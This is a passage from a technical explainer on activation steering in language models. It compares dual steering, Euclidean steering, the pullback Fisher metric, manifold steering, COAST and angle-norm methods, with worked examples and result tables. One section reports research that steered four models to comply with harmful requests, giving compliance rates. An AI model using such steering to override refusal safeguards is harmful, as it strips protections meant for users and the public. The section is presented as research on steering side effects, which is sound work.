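A developer steering from male to female words wants probability to move from "father" to "mother" and from "uncle" to "aunt", while the probability of "friend" stays the same. Park and colleagues formalize this with counterfactual pairs, whose two tokens differ only in the concept, and neutral tokens, which don't express it. They call a distribution concept-factorizable if the same male–female split applies within every pair. The probability of "mother" is then the total probability of "father" and "mother" multiplied by the female share. The off-target distribution consists of the total probability of each pair and the probability of each neutral token.

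Suppose that after "He is my" a model gives the parent pair 0.6, the uncle–aunt pair 0.2 and "friend" 0.2, and that the male share is 99% in both pairs. For concept-factorizable distributions, forward KL separates into two terms:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_0 \,\|\, P) = m_0\,\mathrm{KL}(P_0^W \,\|\, P^W) + \mathrm{KL}(P_0^Z \,\|\, P^Z).$$

Here $P^W$ is the split within pairs, $P^Z$ is the off-target distribution, and $m_0$ is the total probability that the original model gives to pairs (0.8 in the example). If the probe is ideal, its score determines the split, so the first term is the same for every edit that reaches the chosen score. Minimizing forward KL then minimizes the off-target change, which is the second half of the theorem.

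In the example, suppose the unembedding vectors of "mother" and "father" differ by exactly $\beta$, as do those of "aunt" and "uncle". To make the split even without changing the probability of "friend", 0.294 of probability has to move from "father" to "mother" and 0.098 from "uncle" to "aunt". This changes the average unembedding vector by $0.392\beta$, so the ideal edit is a step along the probe in mean coordinates.

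Adding $\beta$ to the activation raises the logits of "mother" and "aunt" and lowers those of "father" and "uncle" by the same amount. If "friend" lies halfway between the male and female words along the probe, its logit does not change.

| | Before | Dual steering to 50% female | Euclidean steering to 50% female | Either method to 99% female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "father" | 0.594 | 0.300 | 0.166 | 0.006 |
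| "mother" | 0.006 | 0.300 | 0.166 | 0.594 |
| "uncle" | 0.198 | 0.100 | 0.055 | 0.002 |
| "aunt" | 0.002 | 0.100 | 0.055 | 0.198 |
| "friend" | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.557 | 0.200 |

Halfway through, Euclidean steering has nearly tripled the probability of "friend", for the same reason as in the three-token example. The two methods agree once the split has fully reversed, so a developer who compared them only at full strength would miss how much they differ for a partial correction.

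### When the additive step is optimal

Let $\delta$ be a displacement, such as a difference of mean activations. It assigns each token $y$ the number $\delta\cdot\gamma_y$, and the average of this number over the model's outputs is $\delta\cdot\phi$. If the developer fixes this average, instead of a probe score, and minimizes reverse KL, the best intervention is to add a multiple of $\delta$ to the final activation.

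The earlier proof works here if we exchange the roles of the coordinates. The gradient of reverse KL with respect to the mean coordinates is $\lambda - \lambda_0$, which must be a multiple of $\delta$ at the minimum. So the solution is $\hat\lambda = \lambda_0 + t\delta$, the ordinary additive step.

A similar calculation gives a condition for the two remaining combinations. Below, $\hat H$ is the covariance of the unembedding vectors under the edited model's probabilities.

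| What the edit must achieve | Condition for smallest forward KL | Condition for smallest reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| A given probe score, $\beta\cdot\lambda$ | $\hat\phi = \phi_0 + t\beta$ (dual steering) | $\hat\lambda = \lambda_0 + t\hat H^{-1}\beta$ |
| A given expected token feature, $\delta\cdot\phi$ | $\hat\phi = \phi_0 + t\hat H\delta$ | $\hat\lambda = \lambda_0 + t\delta$ (additive step) |

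The optimal edit depends on both the divergence and how the developer states the goal. If the goal is a fixed probe score, minimizing reverse KL requires multiplying the probe by an inverse covariance, so preferring reverse KL doesn't by itself justify adding the probe to an activation. Adding a vector unchanged is optimal when the vector is a displacement and the goal is an average over outputs.

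The additive step also comes with a weaker guarantee about other tokens. Park and colleagues show that reverse KL separates into similar terms,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_0) = m\,\mathrm{KL}(P^W \,\|\, P_0^W) + \mathrm{KL}(P^Z \,\|\, P_0^Z),$$

except that $m$ is the probability that the edited model gives to pairs. An edit can shrink the first term by moving probability out of the pairs altogether. In the table above, dual steering to an even split has a reverse KL of 1.29 nats. Euclidean steering has only 1.02, even though it sends more than a third of the probability to "friend". A developer who minimizes reverse KL is accepting this kind of leakage.

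### Computing the step

A developer can't simply add $t\beta$ to the mean coordinates and convert back. The average unembedding vector always lies within the convex hull of the unembedding vectors, the smallest convex region that contains them all, and no activation corresponds to a point outside it. Park and colleagues instead follow the path in small steps. A small change $\Delta\lambda$ in the activation changes the mean coordinates by about $H\Delta\lambda$, where $H$ is the covariance of the unembedding vectors under the current probabilities, so each step has to solve

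$$H\,\Delta\lambda = \varepsilon\beta.$$

This often fails when the model is confident. If nearly all the probability is on "father" and "uncle", the covariance reflects only the difference between those two tokens. The direction from "father" to "mother" then has almost no variance, so the equation has no usable solution. Solving it divides each component of $\beta$ by the variance in that component's direction, so a variance of one millionth multiplies the component by a million. The resulting step goes mostly into directions that hardly affect the current prediction.

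The remedy is to add a small constant $\alpha$ to every variance. The algorithm repeats these operations:

1. Compute the model's current probabilities and keep the 20,000 most likely of Gemma's roughly 262,000 tokens.
2. Solve $(H + \alpha I)v = \beta$ for $v$.
3. Move the activation a fixed distance along $v$.

Park and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.005, which caps the multiplication at 200. They solve the equation with about 20 iterations of the conjugate gradient method, which multiplies $H$ by vectors without building the full matrix. They stop steering when the probability of the target concept, relative to its alternative, reaches 0.9999. When the model starts out very confident, the early steps mostly spread probability over more tokens. This gives the concept direction some variance, so later steps can follow that direction.

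The actual path therefore only approximates the one in the theorem. Park and colleagues measured how well each change in mean coordinates lined up with the probe. The alignment was imperfect at first, rose as steering continued, and fell near the edge of the convex hull. It was still higher than under Euclidean steering.

Regularization also reintroduces the Euclidean metric. If $\alpha$ is much larger than every variance, $H$ has little effect and $v$ is close to $\beta/\alpha$, so a step of fixed length along $v$ is nearly the Euclidean step. With a smaller positive $\alpha$, the identity matrix in the regularizer still makes the result depend on the coordinates, most of all in directions where the variance is small.

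*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) tested this dependence for a regularized step of the same form. The step kept its direction to within $10^{-12}$ when the regularizer was transformed along with the coordinates, but its direction changed substantially when the regularizer was reset to the identity matrix. Dual steering as Park and colleagues implement it therefore depends more on the choice of coordinates than the version in their theorem does.

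### Experiments on Gemma-3-4B and MetaCLIP-2

Park and colleagues compared the two methods on one language model and one model that matches captions with images. For the language model, Gemma-3-4B, they used a Claude model to help build a list of more than 300 token pairs. The concepts were changing a verb to its third-person, "-ing" or past form, and changing English to French. They took final activations from 10,000 passages of web text and kept the contexts whose three most likely next tokens belonged to the relevant half of the pairs and had a combined probability of at least 0.7.

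In MetaCLIP-2, a caption's vector serves as the final activation and each image's vector as an unembedding vector, so softmax gives a probability for every image in a collection. The concepts were changes of color or shape in synthetic pictures and changes of object in photographs, such as dog to cat or carrot to broccoli. A picture of a dog with a bicycle and one of a cat with a bicycle form a counterfactual pair. A picture of a dog with a cat has no counterpart, so steering should leave its probability unchanged.

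They made two directions for each concept. One is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, and the other is the same difference computed in mean coordinates. Both directions separated held-out contexts with the concept from those without it well enough to serve as probes. They used each direction with each steering method.

They compared the methods at equal probabilities of the target concept, using three measures of off-target change:

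- **Probability on counterfactual pairs.** An ideal edit keeps the total constant.
- **Forward KL between off-target distributions.** An ideal edit keeps it at zero.
- **Change in rank.** For each token or pair, they take the change in the inverse of its rank and weight it by its original probability. A token with probability 0.5 that drops from first place to second adds $0.5 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.25$.

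The total probability on pairs is the most direct test for leakage, which some other measures would not detect. *FishBack* compares the distributions over tokens outside the concept after rescaling each to sum to 1. By this measure, Euclidean steering in the table above causes no off-target change, because "friend" is the only token outside the concept and its rescaled probability is 1 both before and after steering.

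Both methods raised the probability of the target concept to nearly 1. Dual steering preserved the off-target distribution better on all three measures, and Park and colleagues report that this held for both kinds of direction. In one context ending "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", dual steering moved probability directly from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates", while Euclidean steering moved a large share of it to the word "to" along the way. When Park and colleagues steered "a photo of one cat" toward dogs, the top match under Euclidean steering at intermediate strengths was a picture of a cat and a dog together.

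Their interpolation experiments suggest why the picture with both animals did so well. The model's probability for a black-and-white dog was substantially higher halfway between "a black dog" and "a white dog" in natural coordinates than at either end. A straight line in natural coordinates favors outputs that are fairly likely under both descriptions, while one in mean coordinates gives something closer to a mixture, in which black dogs and white dogs both stay likely.

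Dual steering minimizes forward KL, so its design nearly guarantees a good score on the forward KL of the off-target distribution. The results for the other two measures, pair probability and ranks, are more informative because the algorithm doesn't optimize either one directly.

### Cases where Euclidean steering works

Euclidean steering also sometimes preserves the off-target distribution, when the total probability on pairs stays roughly constant during the edit. The weight $m$ in the formula for reverse KL is then roughly constant too, so the additive step cannot benefit from leakage. This happens, for example, when almost all the probability is already on paired tokens and the direction raises their logits relative to those of neutral tokens. Probability then moves among the paired tokens.

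Park and colleagues found that Euclidean steering often met this condition when the direction was a difference of average activations. It preserved the total on pairs and kept off-target KL low for several concepts, but the ranking of off-target tokens could still change considerably.

The type argument predicts some of this pattern. A difference of average activations is a displacement, so it can be added to an activation without a type mismatch. Like a probe, a difference of average mean coordinates is made of unembedding vectors, so it should be added in mean coordinates instead.

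| | Add it to the activation | Add it to the mean coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of average activations | types match | types don't match |
| Difference of average mean coordinates | types don't match | types match |

The fairest test of the geometry would compare the two combinations whose types match, and the gap between them is narrower than in the main results. But dual steering also did well with a difference of average activations, where the types are mismatched in the opposite direction, so types alone can't explain its advantage. A developer who already has a mean-difference vector has less reason to switch methods than one who has only a probe.

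### The causal inner product

Three of the same researchers, Park, Choe and Veitch, had earlier proposed using a causal inner product to convert probes into displacements. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023) starts from pairs of concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's gender and its language. French and English both have words for "king" and "queen", so either concept can change without the other. A causal inner product must make the two concept directions in every such pair perpendicular.

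Finding one directly would require reliable directions for thousands of concepts. They get around this by assuming that independent concepts are uncorrelated across words picked at random from the vocabulary. Knowing that a random word is French, for instance, reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption still leaves one free number for every dimension of the activation, and Park, Choe and Veitch say they have no principle for choosing these numbers. They set them all to 1, which gives a simple rule for turning a concept's unembedding direction $\bar\gamma_W$ into a steering direction:

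$$\bar\lambda_W = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\bar\gamma_W .$$

Without regularization, the first step of dual steering has the same form as steering with the causal inner product, but its covariance changes with the prompt. The causal inner product gives the same steering vector for every prompt, so a developer computes it only once.

Park, Choe and Veitch prove that adding an ideal steering direction of this kind makes the target concept more likely without changing the relative odds of words that differ only in an independent concept. For example, if the next word is either "king" or "roi" (French for "king"), steering gender doesn't change the odds between them.

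Park and colleagues later objected that keeping the odds between particular words constant doesn't keep their probabilities constant. The odds depend on the difference between two logits, while a probability also depends on every other logit through softmax. In the table of family words, Euclidean steering keeps "father" three times as likely as "uncle", and "mother" three times as likely as "aunt", at every strength. But halfway through, the probability of "friend" has risen from 0.20 to 0.56. A developer who checked only the odds between paired words would miss this increase.

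The evidence for the causal inner product is mixed. *When Language Representations Interact* studied 28 contrasts between languages in three models and found the language directions largely separable under this inner product. But near-perpendicular directions may not reveal much. Later work applied the same framework to hierarchies of concepts, and Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that its results on perpendicular directions are trivially true in spaces with many dimensions. According to Yao and colleagues, this argument also covers whitening, which rescales a space so that variance is equal in all directions and can by itself make vectors perpendicular. One could also whiten with a different covariance, such as that of the activations, and *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026)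 describes whitening as a choice that fixes the metric.

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested whether the covariance's specific directions matter. They transferred concept directions from one language to another and compared them with directions found in the second language. Across 17 models and four language pairs, whitening with the real covariance beat plain alignment in 50.3% of cases. Whitening with a fake covariance, which had the same variances along randomly chosen directions, beat plain alignment in 51.0%, so the real directions gave no measurable benefit. The study tested transfer between languages, so it doesn't show that the inner product fails at steering.

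A separate experiment by Acharya and colleagues gives some support to dividing by variance. In Gemma and Llama models, injecting concept vectors along high-variance directions of the unembedding covariance disrupted text prediction significantly more than injecting them along low-variance directions. Multiplying by an inverse covariance shifts an edit toward the low-variance directions, so it may reduce disruption even if the covariance has no special connection to concepts.

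### How well the assumptions hold

The guarantee about off-target tokens depends on the probe being ideal, meaning that all activations with the same score have the same split between male and female words. Park and colleagues found that this didn't hold. At a given score, activations along the dual steering path usually had a lower probability of the target concept than activations from real text. The relationship the probe had learned was accurate for natural contexts but became less accurate as steering moved activations away from them.

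A probe can also learn the wrong concept. Park, Choe and Veitch give the example of French text that is disproportionately about men, which could lead a probe for French to partly measure gender. Dual steering uses a better measure of distance, but it would still make the smallest change that raises a score for a mixture of French and gender.

Real token pairs don't fit the assumptions exactly either. Concept-factorizability requires the same probability split in every pair, but the definition of a concept direction in Park, Choe and Veitch requires only that the unembedding differences point the same way and lets their lengths vary. If one pair's difference is half as long as another's, an activation that makes the female word 90% likely in the longer pair makes it only 75% likely in the shorter one. Some words also share a counterpart. Both "buy" and "purchase" become "acheter" in French,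 so Park and colleagues had to add their probabilities together. They point out that the two steering methods still behave differently without exact factorization. Dual steering did better in their experiments even though the assumptions failed, so the theorem can't fully account for the results.

None of these concepts is relevant to safety, and the method may not carry over easily. A verb and its third-person form differ in one respect, but a token that begins a refusal, such as "Sorry", has no counterpart that differs only in compliance. Sycophancy is a property of a whole reply and depends on whether the user was right. A probe for either behavior could still supply a direction for dual steering, but without token pairs a developer would lose both the guarantee about off-target tokens and the main way to measure it.

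The experiments also cover only the final activation, but developers often steer at earlier layers. The results may therefore understate the benefit of measuring edits by their effect on outputs. Picozzi found that edits measured this way had the largest advantage over Euclidean ones in the early and middle layers, and that the advantage shrank toward the output.

The measurements also cover only a single next token. In a full reply, each changed token becomes part of the context for later ones, so small changes can accumulate. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) edits the final activation at every position of a reply. It uses optimized vectors rather than a concept direction. The optimization maximizes the score from a reward model or a set of software tests, minus a penalty based on the Fisher metric. The paper proves that the gradient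 of this penalty matches that of reverse KL over the whole reply when the edits are small, but the proof doesn't cover large edits.

The method had the highest or joint-highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task, across four models and two tasks (answering questions from online forums and writing code). Entesari and colleagues also compared penalties on a 1.2-billion-parameter model, using 100 of the forum questions. The KL figures are reverse KL, summed over the tokens of replies written by the unedited model.

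| Penalty on the edit | Reward | Euclidean length of the edit | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher metric | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| None | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
| Direct estimate of KL | 8.49 | 459 | 120.1 |
| Euclidean length | 8.39 | 48 | 0.9 |
| No steering, best of 256 replies | 8.89 | – | – |

The Fisher penalty reached a higher reward than no penalty, with less than a third of the KL. The comparison with the Euclidean penalty is less clear, because that penalty kept the edits so small that they barely changed the output, and the reward was lower than picking the best of 256 ordinary replies achieved. A weaker Euclidean penalty would have allowed larger edits, and Entesari and colleagues caution that their results don't establish the best trade-off available to each method. The same reward model guided the edits and graded the replies, so part of the gain could come from exploiting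 its errors.

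## Measuring distance at intermediate layers

Developers usually steer well before the final layer. In the sycophancy example with Llama-2-7b-chat, the edit was at layer 15, so about half of the model's layers still had to process the edited activation before softmax produced probabilities. The theorem behind dual steering covers only the final activation, so a developer who wants to keep an edit at layer 15 small first has to decide what makes two activations at that layer close. Researchers have measured closeness by how much the next-token prediction changes, by where the model's activations normally lie, and by treating an activation's angle and norm (its length) separately.

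### Distance by effect on the next token

Let $h$ be the activation at an intermediate layer for the last token of a prompt. Let $f$ be the function that the remaining layers compute, so that the final activation is $\lambda = f(h)$. A small edit $\delta$ to $h$ changes $\lambda$ by about $J\delta$, where the Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of each entry of $\lambda$ with respect to each entry of $h$. At the final layer, the Fisher metric $H$ gives a small change $\Delta\lambda$ a KL divergence of about $\frac12\Delta\lambda^\top H\,\Delta\lambda$. Substituting $J\delta$ for $\Delta\lambda$ gives

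$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta, \qquad G = J^\top H J .$$

*FishBack* calls $G$ the pullback Fisher metric because it carries the Fisher metric back from the final activation to an earlier layer. According to *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026), $G$ also accounts for most of the curvature of the prediction loss around activations from which the model already predicts well. Such an activation can therefore move in directions to which $G$ assigns little length without making the prediction much worse.

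Now take a probe $\beta$ on the final activation. An edit $\delta$ changes its score by about $\beta\cdot J\delta$, which equals $q\cdot\delta$ with $q = J^\top\beta$. To raise the score by $\rho$ at the lowest cost, we minimize $\frac12\delta^\top G\delta$ among the edits with $q\cdot\delta = \rho$. As in the proof for dual steering, $G\delta$ then has to be a multiple of $q$. If $G$ is invertible, the best edit is

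$$\delta^\star = \frac{\rho}{q^\top G^{-1} q}\,G^{-1}q .$$

Replacing $G$ with the identity matrix makes this a Euclidean step along $q$. At the final layer, $J$ is the identity and $q = \beta$, so the direction becomes $H^{-1}\beta$, the first step of dual steering without regularization.

The formula describes the same edit in any linear coordinates, since $G$ and $q$ transform along with the activations. In practice $G$ is too close to singular to invert, so *FishBack* adds the median positive eigenvalue to every eigenvalue. Rescaling all the activations by the same factor then doesn't change the edit, but stretching a single entry still does, as with the regularizer in dual steering.

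### Tests on verb forms

*FishBack* tested this direction on GPT-2 Small, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. It used the same three verb forms as Park and colleagues, none of which is relevant to safety, and selected contexts by the same criterion. Each method steered each context until the new verb form had a probability of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 relative to the old one. A case counted only if both methods in a comparison reached the same level.

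The table gives the median ratio of the other method's off-target KL to the pullback method's, so a value above 1 favors the pullback method.

| Compared with | GPT-2 Small, layers 3–11 | Llama-3-8B, layers 8 and 16 | Qwen3-8B, layers 6 and 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of five steering methods | 1.42–6.52 | 2.20–3.50 | 1.77–3.61 |
| Same procedure with a Euclidean metric | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Best of the five in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

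The middle row is the most useful for choosing a measure because its two procedures share the same $q$ and differ only in the metric. Most developers don't use $q$ and instead add a fixed difference of mean activations, which is one of the five methods in the first row and had the smallest disadvantage on GPT-2 Small. The last row compares the pullback method with the best of the five methods, picked separately for each case after seeing the results. No developer could do that in practice, and the pullback method still had lower off-target KL in 64% to 67% of those cases.

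On Qwen3-8B, the figure of 2.45 is based on a selected group of cases. Euclidean steps reached only 23% to 36% of their targets on this model, depending on the layer, while the pullback method reached 68% to 75%. *FishBack* also applies steps that differ slightly from those in the formula. They keep a fixed share of their length along $q$, to guarantee progress toward the target, and use the metric only to choose the rest.

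About three-quarters of the way through the 8B models, the advantage mostly disappears. Only 1 of 18 comparisons remained statistically significant at layer 24 of Llama-3-8B, and only 2 of 18 at layer 27 of Qwen3-8B. On GPT-2 Small, all 18 were significant at layer 11, the deepest layer tested.

*FishBack* attributes the loss to a flatter metric, in which equal-sized steps in different directions differ less in measured distance, so choosing a direction carefully helps less. This fits Qwen3-8B, where the ratio between the largest and smallest measured eigenvalues is about 40 times lower at layer 27 than at layer 6. It fits Llama-3-8B less well, because the ratio is about 4,000 at both layer 16 and layer 24, yet 10 of 18 comparisons were significant at layer 16.

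The measure of off-target change may also affect the results, because it can't detect probability moving from verbs to other words. The deepest layers could therefore have more off-target change than these figures show.

The method takes much more compute than adding a stored vector. Even with an approximation that never builds $G$, it needs the equivalent of about 280 partial forward passes for each context before steering begins.

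### How few directions affect the next token

The pullback metric differs from Euclidean length mainly because most directions hardly affect the next token. Effective rank, a standard summary of this concentration, is the number of equally important directions that would spread the effect as widely as the actual ones do. In *FishBack*, the median effective rank of $G$ on GPT-2 Small ranged from 18 of 768 at layer 3 to 131 at layer 11. On the 8B models it was between 3 and 6 of 4,096, although the calculation covered only the 50 or so strongest directions.

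Training appears to produce much of this concentration. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) measured the Jacobian from the first to the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B and found an effective rank of 6.7. In OLMo, the effective rank fell from about 326 before training to 42 after 1.41 million steps. These measurements exclude softmax, so the layers themselves account for a large part of the concentration.

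Kerce (2026), in *Stream separation improves Bregman conditioning in transformers*, measured a different matrix, the softmax covariance $H$, at intermediate layers. In standard transformers, $H$ had an effective rank of 8 in 516 dimensions. Splitting the residual stream into separate streams raised the effective rank by up to 22, and training each layer to predict tokens directly helped less. The cosine similarity between a concept's direction in natural coordinates and its direction in mean coordinates predicted how well steering worked at a layer, with a threshold near 0.3. Kerce argues that linear safety interventions depend on this geometry, but measured only steering effectiveness on downstream tasks.

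A developer shouldn't substitute $H$ for $G$ at an intermediate layer, because $H$ leaves out what the remaining layers do. When *FishBack* tried this, the resulting direction at early and middle layers of the 8B models was almost parallel to $q$ (cosine similarity about 0.95). It reached only 13% to 37% of its targets, and its off-target KL was statistically indistinguishable from that of Euclidean steps. The low rank that Kerce found is more a warning about applying final-layer geometry at earlier layers than a measurement of how much an edit there would change the model's output.

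### Distance from ordinary activations

A model's activations on real text occupy a small part of activation space. Researchers often picture this part as a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. An activation is off-manifold if it lies far from any activation the unedited model produces.

Editing can easily create such activations, even from ordinary ones. Suppose a class of activations fills a disc of radius 1 centered on the origin. Combining the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the origin. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They also found in practice that edits along mean-difference vectors and two other common interventions produced activations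 unlike the model's natural ones, even when the resulting behavior looked right.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tried to keep edits on the manifold. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the activations at layer 28 over all questions with the same answer. The seven averages formed a loop in calendar order. The researchers fitted a smooth curve through them and steered from one day to another, either along the curve or along a straight line.

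A straight line between distant days passes through the middle of the loop. If the days were evenly spaced on a circle, the point halfway between Monday and Thursday would be less than a quarter of the radius from the center and not close to any day. In the model, steering along the curve moved probability from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday and Thursday, while steering along a straight line made it jump between days that aren't neighbors. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a plain-language account by the interpretability company Goodfire, adds that some of the probability went to tokens that aren't days.

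To quantify the difference, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve to the model's unedited output distributions, then summed the distance of each steered output from that curve along the path.

| Concept | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Both paths end at the same activation, so a developer who wants to replace Monday with Thursday completely gets the same result either way. The comparison therefore concerns partial edits. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) gives another example of a partial edit going wrong. It moved last-layer activations in a straight line from those for which the model predicted numbers around 300 toward those for 700. When the average prediction reached 500, the predictions had spread out far more than they should have.

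Wurgaft and colleagues define a metric that multiplies squared length by a factor that is small where ordinary activations are dense and large where they are sparse, so the shortest path curves through the dense region. They also searched for activations that would make the output follow its own natural curve. These activations traced a path similar to the fitted one, which suggests that, for these concepts, choosing edits by their effect on the output gives similar results to choosing them by their distance from ordinary activations. The evidence is incomplete because the search covered only 32 dimensions of the activation space, and the comparison would have missed any differences outside the directions in which the fitted path extends.

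Fitting the curve requires knowing how a concept's values relate to one another, which is easy for weekdays but hard for sycophancy. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) proposes learning the manifold from unlabeled activations, which would remove part of the difficulty. Wurgaft and colleagues leave refusal and sycophancy to future work.

### Making common directions expensive

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, also use ordinary activations, but almost in the opposite way. Their method, COAST, fixes the cosine similarity that the edited activation must have with a steering direction and keeps the activation's norm unchanged. Among the activations that meet both conditions, it looks for the $x$ that minimizes

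$$(x-h)^\top \Sigma\,(x-h), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[h_{\mathrm{ref}}h_{\mathrm{ref}}^\top],$$

where the average runs over activations $h_{\mathrm{ref}}$ from a reference text. The quantity is the average squared change in the activation's inner product with a reference activation. It makes a change expensive in directions where ordinary activations are large, on the reasoning that many of the model's features lie there and the edit would disturb them. Manifold steering makes it cheap to move through regions where activations are common, whereas COAST makes it expensive to move along directions in which they vary a lot.

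To test COAST, Nguyen and colleagues steered four models to comply with harmful requests and measured how often the models complied and how accurately they answered six small benchmarks. At equal rates of compliance, accuracy was up to 20% higher with COAST than with adding a vector.

Comparing COAST with Slerp, which rotates the activation straight toward the steering direction, is a fairer test of the weighting because COAST reduces to Slerp when it weights every direction equally. The figures are averages over a range of steering strengths.

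| Model | Harmful requests answered, Slerp | Harmful requests answered, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |

Accuracy changed by at most about a third of a percentage point on benchmarks of 100 questions each, so COAST's weighting contributed little. Nearly all of its advantage over adding a vector therefore seems to come from features it shares with Slerp, such as keeping the norm fixed.

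Nguyen and colleagues also report that accuracy on Qwen2.5-14B fell as their measure of damage rose, with a correlation stronger than −0.9 on every benchmark. But the data points came from different steering strengths, and stronger steering increases almost any measure of size, so ordinary length might have correlated about as well.

### Angle and norm

Adding a steering vector changes both the direction and the norm of an activation, by amounts that depend on the activation. Suppose two activations are perpendicular to a steering vector with a norm of 10. If the first activation has a norm of 10, adding the vector raises its cosine similarity with the vector from 0 to 0.71 and its norm by 41%. If the second has a norm of 20, the similarity rises to only 0.45 and the norm rises by 12%.

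Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, propose setting the two effects separately. They write the edited activation as

$$y = \beta r\left(\gamma s + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,v\right),$$

where $r$ is the original norm and $s$ is the steering direction. The vector $v$ is the direction of whatever remains of the activation after removing its component along $s$. The developer chooses the cosine similarity $\gamma$ and the change in norm $\beta$.

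The experiments covered seven models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, using data on two safety-related concepts, truthfulness and toxicity, and two sentiment datasets. Probes given only an activation's direction did about as well as probes given the whole activation, while probes given only its norm did little better than chance. The information about these concepts is therefore almost entirely in the activation's direction.

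The norm still affected the quality of the text. At $\gamma = 0.7$, raising the norm by 20% cut perplexity (a measure of how poorly the model predicts ordinary text) by a factor of about 1.8. Scores for the steered behavior stayed within about 2.5 percentage points across all norms tested. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a strongly steered activation of fixed norm has little room left for other information. The arithmetic is consistent with this. If an activation starts perpendicular to $s$, setting $\gamma$ to 0.7 at a fixed norm shrinks everything else in it to 71% of its original size. Raising the norm by 20% brings that back to 86%.

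A more mechanical explanation is that the same layer output rotates a longer activation less. Most transformer layers normalize the activation before using it, so the next layer receives the same input whatever the norm, but each layer adds its output to the unnormalized activation. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and another of its results complicates both. When the researchers added a fixed vector to every token instead of enforcing a fixed $\gamma$, restoring the original norm afterwards made little difference. The norm may matter mostly when a method forces every token to the same high similarity.

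Whether a fixed norm is a natural constraint depends on the architecture. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) found that norms varied by only 2.5% to 7.3% across inputs in four models. Their method restores the original norm after each edit. Aparin and Gaintseva found similar consistency in Llama and Qwen models but much more variation in Gemma.

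Dalili and colleagues also use distance to decide whether and how strongly to steer. Their method weakens or skips the edit when a prompt's activation is far from the examples used to build it. It outperformed earlier methods in nearly all tests of helpfulness, truthfulness and reduced toxicity, mostly without harming performance on unrelated tasks.

Angles and norms are both computed from the ordinary inner product, so they still depend on the coordinates when treated separately. Stretching one entry of the activation changes both. Separating them describes Euclidean edits more precisely, but it doesn't settle which distance measure to use.

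### A case where the measures disagree

Suppose an intermediate activation has two entries, and raising either by 1 raises a concept's score by 1. A change $(\delta_1, \delta_2)$ shifts the next-token distribution by a KL divergence of $\frac12(\delta_1^2 + 0.1\,\delta_2^2)$ nats, so moving the second entry has less effect on the distribution than moving the first by the same amount. In ordinary text, the entries vary independently around zero, with standard deviations of 2 for the first and 0.25 for the second. A developer wants to raise the score by 1, starting from the average activation.

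| What the edit minimizes | Edit | Next-token KL (nats) | Distance from average (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the next token | (0.09, 0.91) | 0.045 | 3.6 |
| Distance in standard deviations | (0.98, 0.02) | 0.485 | 0.5 |
| COAST's weighting, without its constraints on norm and angle | (0.02, 0.98) | 0.049 | 3.9 |
| Euclidean length | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.138 | 2.0 |

The edit with the smallest effect on the next token produces an activation that almost never occurs in the model on its own. The edit that stays closest to ordinary activations changes the next-token prediction more than ten times as much. COAST's weighting uses no information about the output, but it gives nearly the same result as the output-based measure here because the entry that varies most also affects the next token most. If the variances were reversed, it would favor the edit in the second row.

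The measures also respond differently to a change of coordinates. If we double the first entry everywhere and adjust the next layer to compensate, the next-token KL and the number of standard deviations of any given edit stay the same. COAST's measure for that entry becomes 16 times as large, because both the squared change and its weight quadruple. It therefore fails the invariance test from the argument about arbitrary coordinates, although a measure based on ordinary activations can pass it.

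### Effects on later tokens

The main objection to the pullback metric is that it measures an edit's effect on only the next token. Unlike the final activation, an intermediate one also affects later tokens directly, because attention heads at later positions use keys and values computed from it. An edit at layer 8 changes the keys and values in the layers above it, and the model keeps using them for the rest of the reply. A direction can therefore have no effect on the next token but still change later ones.

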